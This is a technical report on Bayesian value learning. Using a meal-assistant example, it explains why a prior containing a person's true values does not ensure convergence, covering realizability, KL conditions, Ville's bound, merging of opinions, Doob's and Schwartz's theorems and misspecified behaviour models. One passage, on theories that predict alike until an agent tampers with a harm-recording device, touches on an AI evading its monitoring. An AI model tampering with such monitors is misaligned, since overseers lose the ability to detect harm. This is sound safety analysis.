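# Why a true hypothesis in the prior does not ensure that a value learner converges to the right values

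## What a value learner is, and what it means for the truth to be in its prior

Value learning is the problem of getting a machine to find out what a person wants without anyone having to write it down in advance. Researchers mostly have the machine infer this from behaviour, as de Font-Reaulx notes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), even though people care about much more than their actions can show. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that studies this inference, works back from an agent's actions to a reward function that would explain those actions. A reward function is a numerical score for outcomes. A value learner is an agent that assigns probabilities to what a person might value, updates them on the person's behaviour, and acts on them.

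Several theorems show that a learner of this kind ends up correct if it observes for long enough, but they usually assume realizability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, define this as the assumption that the learner's prior gives at least some probability to the true environment, the one that produces the observations. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth". For a value learner, the truth includes both a person's values and how the person turns them into choices. A prior can contain the correct values without containing the correct account of how they lead to choices.

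### A meal assistant and Bayes' rule

Suppose a meal assistant has to learn whether its user values healthy meals or snacks. The user's value, v, is +1 if the user prefers healthy meals and −1 if the user prefers snacks. The assistant's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before it has seen any choices, is 1/2 for each value. At each mealtime the user picks a healthy meal or a snack. The assistant assumes that the user picks the healthy meal with probability 1/(1 + e^−v), which is 0.731 when v = +1 and 0.269 when v = −1. It therefore expects a user who prefers healthy meals to still pick the snack about 27% of the time.

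The formula is the assistant's behaviour model, its assumption about how values produce choices. It gives the likelihood in Bayes' rule, the probability of the observed choice under each candidate value. To get the posterior, the assistant multiplies each value's prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one. After a single healthy meal, the products are 0.5 × 0.731 and 0.5 × 0.269, so the posterior probability of v = +1 is 0.731.

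The arithmetic is simpler in log-odds: the natural logarithm of the probability of v = +1 divided by the probability of v = −1. Even odds are log-odds of 0, and Bayes' rule turns into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln [ P(choice | v = +1) / P(choice | v = −1) ]

Each healthy meal adds ln(0.731/0.269) to the log-odds, which is exactly 1 because the ratio of 1/(1 + e^−1) to 1/(1 + e) is e. Each snack subtracts 1, so the assistant needs to track only how far healthy meals outnumber snacks. After seven healthy meals and three snacks, in any order, the log-odds are 4 and the probability that the user prefers healthy meals is 0.982.

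This is a small version of the model in Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), which puts a prior over reward functions and makes the likelihood of an action grow exponentially with the long-run reward it leads to. The model also assumes that the person's way of choosing stays the same over time, which lets a learner multiply the likelihoods of separate choices. The exponent contains a parameter for how reliably the person picks the better option. Setting that parameter to 1, for two meals whose worth to the user differs by v, gives the assistant's formula.

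*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still uses the same form. At a setting of 0, the person chooses at random, and as the setting rises, the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. If the meal assistant's designer had chosen 3 instead of 1, each meal would move the log-odds by 3. So the designer's guess about how reliably the user picks the best action determines how much each choice shifts the assistant's beliefs.

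### What "the truth is in the prior" can mean

A full hypothesis about the user consists of a value and a behaviour model. The meal assistant is uncertain about the value, but its behaviour model is fixed in advance.

Value realizability means that the person's true values are among the learner's hypotheses, whether or not the behaviour model is right. Joint realizability is the stronger condition that the true values and the true behaviour model together form a hypothesis with positive prior probability.

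Value realizability can easily hold without joint realizability. Suppose the user does value healthy meals, so that v = +1, but gives in to temptation and picks the healthy meal with probability 0.269. Value realizability holds because v = +1 started with a probability of one half, but joint realizability fails because the assistant's only hypothesis with v = +1 predicts healthy meals at a rate of 0.731. Each meal moves the log-odds of v = +1 by 0.269 − 0.731 = −0.462 on average. After twenty meals, the assistant will typically hold odds of about ten thousand to one that the user prefers snacks.

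Steinhardt and Evans give a less artificial case. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. The learner knows how much she dislikes a day of tedious work and has to infer how much she values having the task done. They ran the inference with two models of her behaviour, allowing the same range of values in each. With a model in which Alice is rational apart from random noise, the learner was very confident after six days of waiting that finishing mattered less to her than avoiding the work. With a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, the learner never became confident that she did not care about finishing.

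A designer can often achieve value realizability by adding more values to the list, but joint realizability is much harder because it also requires a true behaviour model. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), the field relies mostly on three behaviour models, one with perfect choice and two with noise, and the real relation between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any of them. A true model of how someone chooses lunch would have to cover hunger, mood, price and the options the assistant had offered. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot, even in principle, hold an exact model of everything that produces its observations.

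Many theorems accept a weaker condition than joint realizability, namely that the prior puts weight near the true probabilities of the data. "Near" needs a measure, and the standard one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). It is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with a given model instead of the true distribution. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, write it out for two outcomes. If the true probability of a healthy meal is p and the model's probability is q, then

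KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p = 0.731 and q = 0.269, the divergence is 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × (−1) = 0.462. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Exchanging the truth and the model generally changes the result, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. In the meal example, when the behaviour model is right, each meal moves the log-odds towards the user's real value by 0.462 on average.

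Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, state the weaker condition: for every positive number ε, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is below ε. This condition matters when values come in degrees. Suppose the prior on v is uniform between −3 and 3, and the true value is 1. The prior probability that v is exactly 1 is zero, so joint realizability technically fails even if the behaviour model is perfect. But the prior gives positive probability to every interval around 1, and the hypotheses close to 1 predict almost as well as the truth. For example, v = 0.9 predicts healthy meals at a rate of 0.711, and its KL divergence from the truth is only about 0.001 per choice. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) shows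 that, with finitely many outcomes, a prior gives weight near the truth in the KL sense exactly when it does so in the ordinary sense, as long as the hypotheses' probabilities stay away from zero.

This condition concerns only the probabilities of choices, not values. The case of the tempted user meets it. The hypothesis v = −1 predicts healthy meals at the true rate of 0.269, so its KL divergence from the truth is zero. A learner is misspecified if none of its hypotheses gives the true probabilities of the data. By that definition, the assistant facing the tempted user is not misspecified, even though it is wrong about the user's values. The phrase "the model is correctly specified" in a proof can therefore refer to either the distribution of the choices or the values behind them, and readers need to check which is meant.

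### What it means to end up correct

"Asymptotically correct" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the learner's predictions become correct with enough data, or that its beliefs about the person's values do, or that its actions do.

With the tempted user, the assistant's predictions become perfect while its belief about v settles on the opposite of the truth. If it then fills the kitchen according to that belief, it buys snacks for someone who wants to eat well. This can happen because nobody observes a value directly. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls such a quantity a latent variable and warns that a model can predict well and still estimate it wrongly. In Steinhardt's example, an analyst estimates what drinks are worth to consumers from data that leave out the weather. People want cold drinks on warm days, and the fitted model has to explain the change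 in demand without the weather. It may attribute the change to another factor that correlates with temperature, or it may push the estimated utilities closer together so that noise can account for the choices. Either way, the variable labelled "utility" can differ from the consumer's actual utility.

A learner can, however, act correctly without having the right values. Ramachandran and Amir therefore measure both how far the estimated reward function is from the true one and how much the person loses when the learner acts on its estimate. If the estimate is ten times the true reward function, the first error can be large, but the loss is zero because the best course of action is the same. They also prove that the learner minimises this loss in expectation by acting on the average reward function under its posterior. For the meal assistant, that average is above zero as soon as healthy meals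 outnumber snacks, so the assistant may stock the right food long before it is sure of v.

How much error a value learner can tolerate depends on the decisions it will face. Suppose healthy food is worth 2 units more to the user than snacks, and the assistant believes the difference is 1. At equal prices, it correctly buys healthy food. If healthy food costs the equivalent of 1.5 units more, it buys snacks, even though healthy food is still the better choice for the user.

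Guarantees for predictions do not carry over to actions either. Demski and Garrabrant discuss AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment. Without realizability, there is still a bound on how much worse its predictions can be than those of any computable predictor, but the existing optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

To get from right predictions to right values, a learner needs identification, meaning different values must predict different data so that enough data can separate them. Bariletto and colleagues call the true parameter identifiable if no other parameter gives the same distribution of observations. The meal assistant as first described meets this condition because its two hypotheses predict healthy meals at different rates, 0.731 and 0.269. Adding the tempted user to its hypotheses restores joint realizability but breaks identifiability,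 because "values healthy meals and gives in" and "values snacks and acts on it" both predict healthy meals at a rate of 0.269. No number of meals will shift the odds between them.

The same problem can arise without temptation. Ramachandran and Amir give an example of a decision problem with four states in which at least three very different reward functions explain the same behaviour, which is why they keep a whole distribution over rewards. A single observation can also be uninformative. In a block-building task that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, a person wants one of two Tetris shapes. Laying the first block is the best move for either shape, so seeing it doesn't change the robot's beliefs.

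### Assistance games and the existence of true values

So far the assistant has mostly watched, but in an assistance game it also acts, and it shares with a person one payoff that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined these games, which are also commonly called by that title, often shortened to CIRL. First, a reward parameter is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, and only the human sees the result. Both then act in the same world, watch each other's actions and collect the same reward. The meal assistant plays such a game once it does the shopping. The user picks lunch, the assistant sees the choice and stocks the kitchen for dinner, and the user's v determines the reward for both. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues,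 2026) studies a repeated version in which the preference may change from round to round, though not in response to what the players do. The assistant sees the human's action and afterwards the reward, but never the preference.

The 2016 definition guarantees value realizability, because the reward parameter is drawn from the robot's prior, but it does not guarantee joint realizability. To infer the reward parameter from the human's actions, the robot needs to know how those actions depend on the parameter, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the human's whole policy supplies that likelihood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as the robot's best response to one assumed policy, that of an expert who acts as if no robot were there. They prove that this policy is generally not the best way for the human to teach, and conclude that designers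 should expect people to depart from it.

Value realizability also assumes that a true value function exists. Spizzirri (2026) doubts this in *The Specification Trap*, starting from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function ranks any two outcomes by giving each a number. If some conflicts between values have no correct ranking, no utility function is the person's true one, and the robot in an assistance game is trying to estimate something that does not exist. On this account, making the robot more uncertain does not help, because it is uncertain only about which utility function the person has and cannot represent the possibility that the person has none.

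One reply is to let the learner keep an incomplete ranking. Spizzirri accepts that as an improvement, but objects that the system must still pick one option when it acts, and that each pick requires a weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision. The argument depends on Berlin's premise, which is influential but contested. De Font-Reaulx instead assumes that human values have a rational structure that lets a learner infer some of them from others. Berlin's premise also matters less for narrow choices. A user choosing between salad and crisps may well have something like a v, but that is harder to assume when a learner has to cover the whole of a person's life. A convergence proof cannot settle whether such a function exists, because it assumes one.

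The checks below begin with what a true hypothesis ensures, then cover whether the behaviour model is right and how much error in it a learner can tolerate. Later checks cover how well the evidence can separate values from biases, how the learner influences that evidence, and what beliefs a learner with a wrong model settles on. The report then applies the same checks to the published guarantees for assistance games, before covering methods for detecting and repairing failures.

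## What a true hypothesis in the prior guarantees

Suppose the meal assistant's assumptions are all correct. The user values healthy meals and picks them with probability 0.731, exactly as the hypothesis v = +1 predicts, so joint realizability holds. The log-odds of v = +1 then rise by 0.462 per choice on average. After 20 choices the expected log-odds are 9.24, or odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the truth.

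Individual runs vary. The most likely result, fifteen healthy meals and five snacks, gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the true hypothesis. There is a 94% chance that the user picks at least twelve healthy meals, which leaves the assistant at least 98% sure of the true hypothesis. There is about a 0.7% chance that the user picks more snacks than healthy meals, in which case the assistant favors the wrong hypothesis.

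*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result as part of a proposal for blocking an AI agent's dangerous actions. The learner has a possibly infinite list of theories, each a different probability distribution. If the true theory has positive prior probability and the observations are independent draws from it, its posterior probability tends to 1. Each observation raises the true theory's log-odds against any rival, on average, by the KL divergence of the rival from the truth.

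The result requires both identification and independent observations. A real user's choices are not independent, because the user gets tired of salad and the assistant changes the menu based on what it has learned. A weaker guarantee still holds without independence.

### Ville's bound: the truth seldom loses much ground

The guarantee limits how far bad luck can push the true hypothesis down. Let M be the probability of all the choices so far under the false hypothesis, v = −1, divided by their probability under the true one. M starts at 1. A healthy meal multiplies it by 0.269/0.731 = 0.368, and a snack multiplies it by 0.731/0.269 = 2.718. Since the user really does pick healthy meals with probability 0.731, the expected multiplier is

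0.731 × (0.269/0.731) + 0.269 × (0.731/0.269) = 0.269 + 0.731 = 1

The true probabilities cancel and leave the sum of the false hypothesis's probabilities, which is always 1. So the expected value of M after the next choice equals its current value. A process with this property is called a martingale, a mathematical model of a fair game. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) gives the same derivation for general distributions.

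Jean Ville drew the consequence in 1939. Imagine a gambler who starts with one coin, whose fortune follows M, and who stops as soon as it reaches some level b. The game is fair, so the gambler's expected final fortune cannot exceed 1. But every time the gambler gets to b, the final fortune is at least b. The probability of getting there therefore satisfies

P(M ever reaches b) ≤ 1/b

With two hypotheses at even prior odds, the posterior probability of the true one is 1/(1 + M). It falls to 1% when M reaches 99, so the chance that this ever happens, even with unlimited data, is at most 1/99, or about 1%.

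For the meal assistant, the exact chance is smaller than Ville's bound. Its log-odds move in whole steps, so M jumps from e^4 = 54.6 to e^5 = 148.4, skipping 99. The chance of ever reaching 148.4 is exactly 1/148.4, or 0.67%. Ville's bound is exact only when the process cannot jump past the threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the gap between the bound and the true probability. In the meal example, the whole gap comes from the jump.

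How well a true hypothesis is protected depends on its prior probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the posterior probability of the true hypothesis always stays above δ times its prior. If the prior is one in a million, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability only that the posterior stays above one in a hundred million. This is a weak guarantee for a designer who included the truth by listing a vast number of hypotheses.

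The bound still holds when the learner's actions shape the data. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of each choice by the user and each action by the assistant, given what has happened before it. The assistant acts on what it has seen and not on v itself, so the probabilities of its actions are the same under both hypotheses and cancel out of M. The expected multiplier is 1 at every step, whatever the assistant puts in the kitchen.

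But M can also stop changing. If the assistant stocks only snacks, both hypotheses predict a snack with certainty, so each observation multiplies M by 1. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which this makes an early loss permanent. The first observation is a 1 with probability δ under the true hypothesis and with certainty under its rival, and the two make identical predictions afterward. With probability δ, the true hypothesis therefore loses probability on the first observation and never regains it. Ville's bound makes it unlikely that a learner will nearly rule out the truth, but it does not ensure that the learner will converge to it.

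A cautious agent can use even this limited guarantee. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that keeps every theory whose posterior probability is high enough relative to the theories ranked above it, and rejects an action if any of the kept theories gives it too high a probability of harm. If the cut-off for keeping a theory is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. In their 2024 simulation, an agent chose among ten slot machines that exploded if the payout went above a limit, and its prior covered 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the payouts. By their formula, a 95% guarantee needs a cut-off below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The agent had few explosions but rejected almost every action when the cut-off was close to zero, and it rejected few actions but had frequent explosions when the cut-off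 was close to 1.

### Merging of opinions: predictions become right

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result about predictions in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). For a value learner, the theorem compares the true forecast of the entire future with the learner's own after each observation. The learner's forecast averages those of its hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If every event to which the learner gives probability zero truly has probability zero, a condition called absolute continuity, then the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give any future event shrinks to zero with true probability 1.

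The condition holds whenever the prior gives the true hypothesis positive probability. If that probability is w, the learner assigns every event at least w times its true probability, so it assigns zero only to events whose true probability is zero.

The proof in *Merging of Opinions*, a set of QuantEcon lecture notes, uses the ratio of the true probability of the data so far to the probability the learner assigned them in advance. If the learner has a true hypothesis, Bayes' rule makes this ratio equal to the truth's posterior probability divided by w. The ratio settles at a finite positive number. Once it has settled, new data no longer favour either the true forecast or the learner's, which can happen only if the two agree.

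The posterior probability of the true hypothesis must converge to a positive number, but that number can be less than 1. Any other hypothesis that keeps positive posterior probability must, in the long run, make the same predictions as the true one. For example, if an assistant cannot tell whether a person eats snacks out of temptation or because they like them, it will eventually predict every meal as well as anyone could without ever learning which explanation is right.

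Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer extended the idea to repeated games in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). If each player's beliefs about the others' strategies contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict the course of the game correctly, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. However, they can remain wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

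The same limit applies to a value learner. The theorem covers only predictions about what follows from the actions the learner actually takes. Two hypotheses that differ only off-path, meaning only about what would follow from actions it does not take, make the same predictions about that future, so merging does not determine the odds between them. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a variable in the data tracks whether harm has occurred under one theory, and whether a recording device has registered harm under another. While the device works, the two theories make the same predictions and their odds never change. Their predictions differ only if the agent tampers with the device, and an agent deciding whether to tamper needs to know which theory is true.

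Absolute continuity is also a demanding condition when the hypotheses form a continuum. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that it is essentially necessary for merging, and a continuous prior fails it whichever single value is true. In QuantEcon's example, two observers watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially expects 11% heads and the other 89%, and both have a smooth prior over every possible rate. The long-run share of heads will be 0.65, but each observer assigns probability zero to exactly that value, so the merging theorem does not cover this coin. Both observers' predictions for the next toss still approach 0.65. In a simulated run, the gap between their forecasts of the whole future fell from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 tosses. The merging theorem also does not cover an assistant with a uniform prior on v between −3 and 3, so other theorems are needed to show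 that it learns.

### Doob's theorem and its exception

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a Bayesian learner will find the true parameter, and not just predict well, under two main conditions. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) states precisely that the parameters must be identifiable and the observations must be independent draws from the true distribution. If the true parameter is drawn at random from the learner's prior, the posterior then concentrates around it with probability 1.

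The proof first shows that endless data would identify the parameter, because the frequency of each outcome gives the distribution and no two parameters share a distribution. The learner's current estimate of any quantity is also its best guess of its later estimates, so the estimates form a martingale. They converge to what the learner would conclude from all the data, which is the true value.

Doob's theorem is limited by its assumption that the parameter is drawn from the learner's own prior. For a fixed parameter, it guarantees success except on some set of parameters to which the prior gives probability zero, and the truth may lie in that set. For example, a learner that puts all its prior probability on a single value will never learn anything, but the theorem still holds for it because every other value belongs to the exception.

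How much the exception matters depends on the prior. If there are finitely or countably many hypotheses and the true one has positive probability, it cannot be in a set of probability zero, so the exception does not apply. Bengio and colleagues use this argument to prove their convergence result. If the hypotheses form a finite-dimensional family and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptional set has zero volume. Miller considers that good enough for many models, but concedes that the theorem cannot be used to determine whether any particular parameter is outside the set. With infinitely many dimensions, the exceptional set can be very large even under a prior that looks sensible.

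Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), accepts Doob's result as completely satisfactory if nature selects the parameter by a random mechanism with known probabilities. An assistance game meets this condition by definition. But a real user's values are not drawn from the designer's prior, so a result that holds "with probability 1 over the prior" may not hold for a given person.

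The proof also depends on an endless stream of data that identifies the parameter. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example where the theorem fails for independent observations from changing distributions. Something similar could happen to an assistant whose menus grew increasingly alike. If each choice carried less information than the one before, the total over an endless run could be finite, and the user's value would remain uncertain.

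Misspecification is a separate problem. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) notes that the martingale argument shows beliefs converge under the learner's own prior, but this does not ensure that they converge under the true distribution if the prior excludes it. Berk's theorem, discussed in the next section, covers that case.

### Schwartz's theorem

Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 removes the exception. It applies to one fixed truth, so a reader can check its conditions for the particular truth in question. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, sets it beside Doob's. The observations are again independent draws from a true distribution, and the theorem concerns any neighbourhood of that distribution, meaning a set that contains everything sufficiently close to it. There are two conditions:

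1. Some sequence of statistical tests can tell the truth apart from every hypothesis outside the neighbourhood. As data accumulate, the chance of wrongly rejecting the truth must go to zero, and so must the worst-case chance of wrongly accepting one of the outside hypotheses.
2. The prior puts weight near the truth in the KL sense, as the previous section defined it, for every positive ε.

The posterior probability of the neighbourhood then tends to 1.

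Both conditions are needed for the argument, which treats the posterior probability of the hypotheses outside the neighbourhood as a fraction. The numerator sums prior probability times likelihood over the outside hypotheses, and the denominator sums the same product over all hypotheses, with both divided by the likelihood of the truth. Hypotheses within ε of the truth lose at most about ε of log-likelihood per observation, so after n observations they keep the denominator above roughly their prior probability times e^(−εn). The tests ensure that the numerator shrinks like e^(−cn) for some fixed positive c. Because condition 2 holds for every ε, we can choose one smaller than c. The numerator then shrinks faster than the bound on the denominator, and the fraction goes to zero.

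Suppose the assistant has a uniform prior on v between −3 and 3, and v is really 1. The hypothesis v = 0.9 has a KL gap of only 0.001 per choice, so after 100 choices its likelihood is typically still about 90% of the true hypothesis's. The hypothesis v = 0, under which the user has no preference, has a gap of 0.111 per choice, and after 100 choices its likelihood is typically about 65,000 times smaller than the true hypothesis's. The prior gives positive probability to values near 1, and these keep their weight while distant values fade. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo prove for such finite-dimensional models that the posterior weight of any closed set of worse-fitting hypotheses shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the set's KL gap.

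Identification matters for Schwartz's first condition. Without identification, a proof may still satisfy the condition by defining neighbourhoods in the space of distributions, but the result then applies only to the distribution of choices, not to the values behind them.

The second condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Kleijn's counterexample, the data come from an interval of known width but unknown position. Shifting the interval even slightly rules out some observations that could occur, so every wrong position has infinite KL divergence from the truth and no prior can meet the condition. The posterior still converges to the right position. A failure of the KL condition is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the learner goes wrong.

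### Priors too thin around the truth

A prior that seems to leave nothing out can still fail Schwartz's second condition. Statisticians often describe such a prior as having "full support", meaning that it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every distribution. But "neighbourhood" here usually has a weaker sense than in the KL condition. Two distributions are close in the weak sense if they give similar averages for any smooth, bounded quantity, even if one gives far less probability to rare outcomes than the other.

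Freedman showed by counterexample that a prior can support the true distribution and still lead the posterior to a wrong one. Take a die with infinitely many faces and estimate the probability of each. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes a version in which the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4. The prior gives positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of that distribution, yet the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Freedman proved that a suitable prior can lead the posterior to any chosen wrong distribution. This can happen because the learner has seen only finitely many faces after any number of rolls, so it relies on the prior for the rest. A hypothesis may match the truth on every common face but give the rare faces far too little probability, which counts heavily against it each time one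 turns up. It can then end up with less posterior weight than a hypothesis that is wrong about the common faces but allows for the rare ones.

Freedman built that prior to fail, and many Bayesians replied that nobody would use it. Diaconis and Freedman answered with a more natural example. A learner estimates an unknown quantity from measurements whose random errors have an unknown distribution. Its prior for the quantity is standard normal. Its prior for the errors is a symmetrised version of the Dirichlet process, a common prior over distributions, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The true quantity is 0 and the true errors are symmetric, so the problem is identified. Yet for some error distributions with three peaks, the learner's estimate ends up near a wrong value γ about half the time and near −γ the other half, even though averaging the measurements would have given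 the right answer.

The failure occurs because every distribution that the Dirichlet process generates puts its probability on separate points. Values drawn from such a distribution repeat, whereas real measurements on a continuous scale never repeat exactly. When no values repeat, the learner can end up estimating the quantity almost as if it knew the errors were Cauchy. The prior then works like a fixed and wrong noise model, even though it seemed to allow for many kinds of noise. This setup is worryingly similar to a natural design for a value learner, which would estimate a value and the distribution of a person's mistakes together.

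Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, gives a simpler case and reports having seen the mistake as a reviewer. An analyst has a prior guess at a distribution and wants the data to determine how much to trust it. In a Dirichlet process, this trust is set by one number, roughly how many observations the guess is worth. If no values repeat, the learner takes this as evidence that the number is large, so it trusts the guess more as data arrive. The overall prior has full support in all three cases below, but the outcome depends on how quickly the analyst's prior for that number falls off. With a half-normal prior, which falls off fast, the learner converges to the true distribution. With a half-Cauchy prior, which falls off slowly, it returns to the original guess and in effect ignores the data. With an exponential prior, it settles permanently on a mixture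 of the true distribution and the guess. If the exponential prior has rate 1, the guess gets about 32% of the weight by Linero's equation.

Whether a value learner is at risk depends on its hypotheses and its data. Doob's theorem shows that an assistant is safe if it has a countable list of hypotheses and assigns positive probability to the true one. An assistant is also safe if it repeatedly observes the same choice between finitely many meals, even if it considers infinitely many values. Freedman proved that with finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the true distribution whenever that distribution is in the prior's support. Diaconis and Freedman add that the same holds for smooth families with finitely many parameters.

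Convergence can fail once the learner has to estimate a whole function, such as how much the user values a meal given its ingredients, its price and the time of day. Each choice may still be a yes or a no, but there are infinitely many possible situations. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, study a similar problem in which a response depends in an unknown way on an infinite sequence of yes-or-no attributes. Their priors mix over functions of the first attribute, the first two, and so on. With normal priors at each level, the learner converges to the true function, whichever it is, but with flat priors it usually fails. According to *Consistency of Bayes estimators of a binary regression function*, which deals with yes-or-no responses, a prior must cover KL neighbourhoods of the truth. It also must not be too spread out, because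 the learner may then fit noise.

A designer cannot always repair such a prior by adding the hypotheses that cause trouble. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* points out that giving a troublesome case positive probability ensures learning in that case, by Doob's theorem, but can make it fail in cases where it previously succeeded. In an example from Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 paper, the prior mixes a Dirichlet process with a single long-tailed distribution. The Dirichlet process alone is reliable for a die with infinitely many faces, but the mixture is unreliable. A claim that the prior "includes everything" therefore does not establish that a learner of this kind will converge to the truth, and a proof needs to establish the KL condition or some substitute for it.

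### What the theorems leave to be checked

- Is the behaviour model right, and if it is only roughly right, how much error can the conclusion tolerate?
- Do different values predict different choices, or does the theorem secure only the distribution of choices?
- Do the learner's own actions keep producing the data that would separate the remaining hypotheses?
- If the learner has infinitely many hypotheses, does its prior give enough weight to those near the truth in the KL sense?
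- If no hypothesis is true, where do the learner's beliefs and actions settle?

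## Check whether the model of human behaviour is right

The theorems in the last section require a hypothesis that matches the true probabilities of the data, or hypotheses that come arbitrarily close. A value learner may have no such hypothesis even when its prior includes the person's true values, because its model of behaviour may be wrong. Suppose the meal assistant's user values healthy meals, so v = +1, but often gives in to temptation and picks them only 40% of the time. The assistant's two hypotheses predict rates of 73.1% and 26.9%. Neither matches the true rate, so the assistant is misspecified. To exclude other problems, suppose also that the choices are independent and the assistant only observes them.

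### Berk's theorem

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, such a learner's posterior ends up confined to the best-fit hypotheses, the ones with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Which hypotheses fit best depends on the true distribution and on which hypotheses the prior supports, but not on how much weight the prior gives each one.

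Esponda and Pouzo sketch a modern proof. Take any closed set C of hypotheses that contains none of the best-fit ones. As in Schwartz's theorem, its posterior probability is a fraction, with the hypotheses in C in the numerator and all hypotheses in the denominator, and the proof measures every likelihood relative to the truth. It then goes as follows:

1. For any one hypothesis, the log of its likelihood relative to the truth is a sum with one term per observation. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value, which is minus the hypothesis's KL divergence. After n observations, the relative likelihood is therefore roughly e^(−n × KL).
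2. Let K be the smallest KL divergence among the hypotheses. Every term in the numerator and the denominator contains the factor e^(−nK), which cancels. All that remains is the gap between each hypothesis's divergence and K.
3. Every hypothesis in C has a gap of at least some positive number ρ, so the numerator shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−ρn).
4. The prior gives some positive probability w to hypotheses with a gap below ρ/2, so the denominator stays above about w × e^(−ρn/2).

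The posterior probability of C is then at most about e^(−ρn/2)/w, which goes to zero exponentially. Using hypotheses with smaller gaps in step 4 brings the rate arbitrarily close to ρ.

The approximation in step 1 must hold for all the hypotheses at once. Esponda and Pouzo ensure this by requiring that the hypotheses form a closed and bounded set, that their probabilities vary continuously, and that no likelihood ratio gets too extreme. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to models with infinitely many dimensions, under conditions on the size of the model and the prior's weight near the best fit.

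Step 2 is why a misspecified learner can become so confident. K measures how badly even the best hypothesis fits, but it drops out of the posterior because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. If every hypothesis fits terribly, the learner will still eventually become certain of the best one, even if it is only slightly better than the rest. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, a coin is fair, but the learner considers only 25%, 30%, 60% and 90% as possible rates of heads, and it becomes certain of 60%.

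Giving up Bayesian updating does not avoid the problem. As Esponda and Pouzo note, Halbert White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the single hypothesis that makes the data most probable, converges to the same best fit.

### The tempted user

For the user who picks healthy meals 40% of the time, the KL divergences of the assistant's two hypotheses are

v = +1: 0.4 ln(0.4/0.731) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.269) = 0.240

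v = −1: 0.4 ln(0.4/0.269) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.731) = 0.040

The assistant converges to the false value because that value fits the choices better. Each healthy meal adds 1 to the log-odds of the true value, and each snack subtracts 1. Since 40% of the choices are healthy meals and 60% are snacks, the log-odds change by an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per choice, which matches the gap of 0.2. After 100 choices, the expected log-odds are −20, or odds of about 2 in a billion.

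More data make the assistant less likely to lean towards the truth, which it does only if healthy meals outnumber snacks. The chance of that is 13% after 20 choices and below 2% after 100, because a small sample is more likely to mask the flaw in the behaviour model by chance.

A better prior does not help for long either. The assistant starts with even odds. If the designer had started it at a million to one in favour of healthy meals, the log-odds would begin at 13.8, and the user's choices would cancel that advantage after about 69 meals on average.

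Ville's bound no longer protects the true hypothesis, because it relied on M, the likelihood of the false hypothesis divided by that of the true one, having an expected multiplier of exactly 1. With this user, the expected multiplier is 0.4 × 0.368 + 0.6 × 2.718 = 1.78, so on average the updates strongly favour the false hypothesis.

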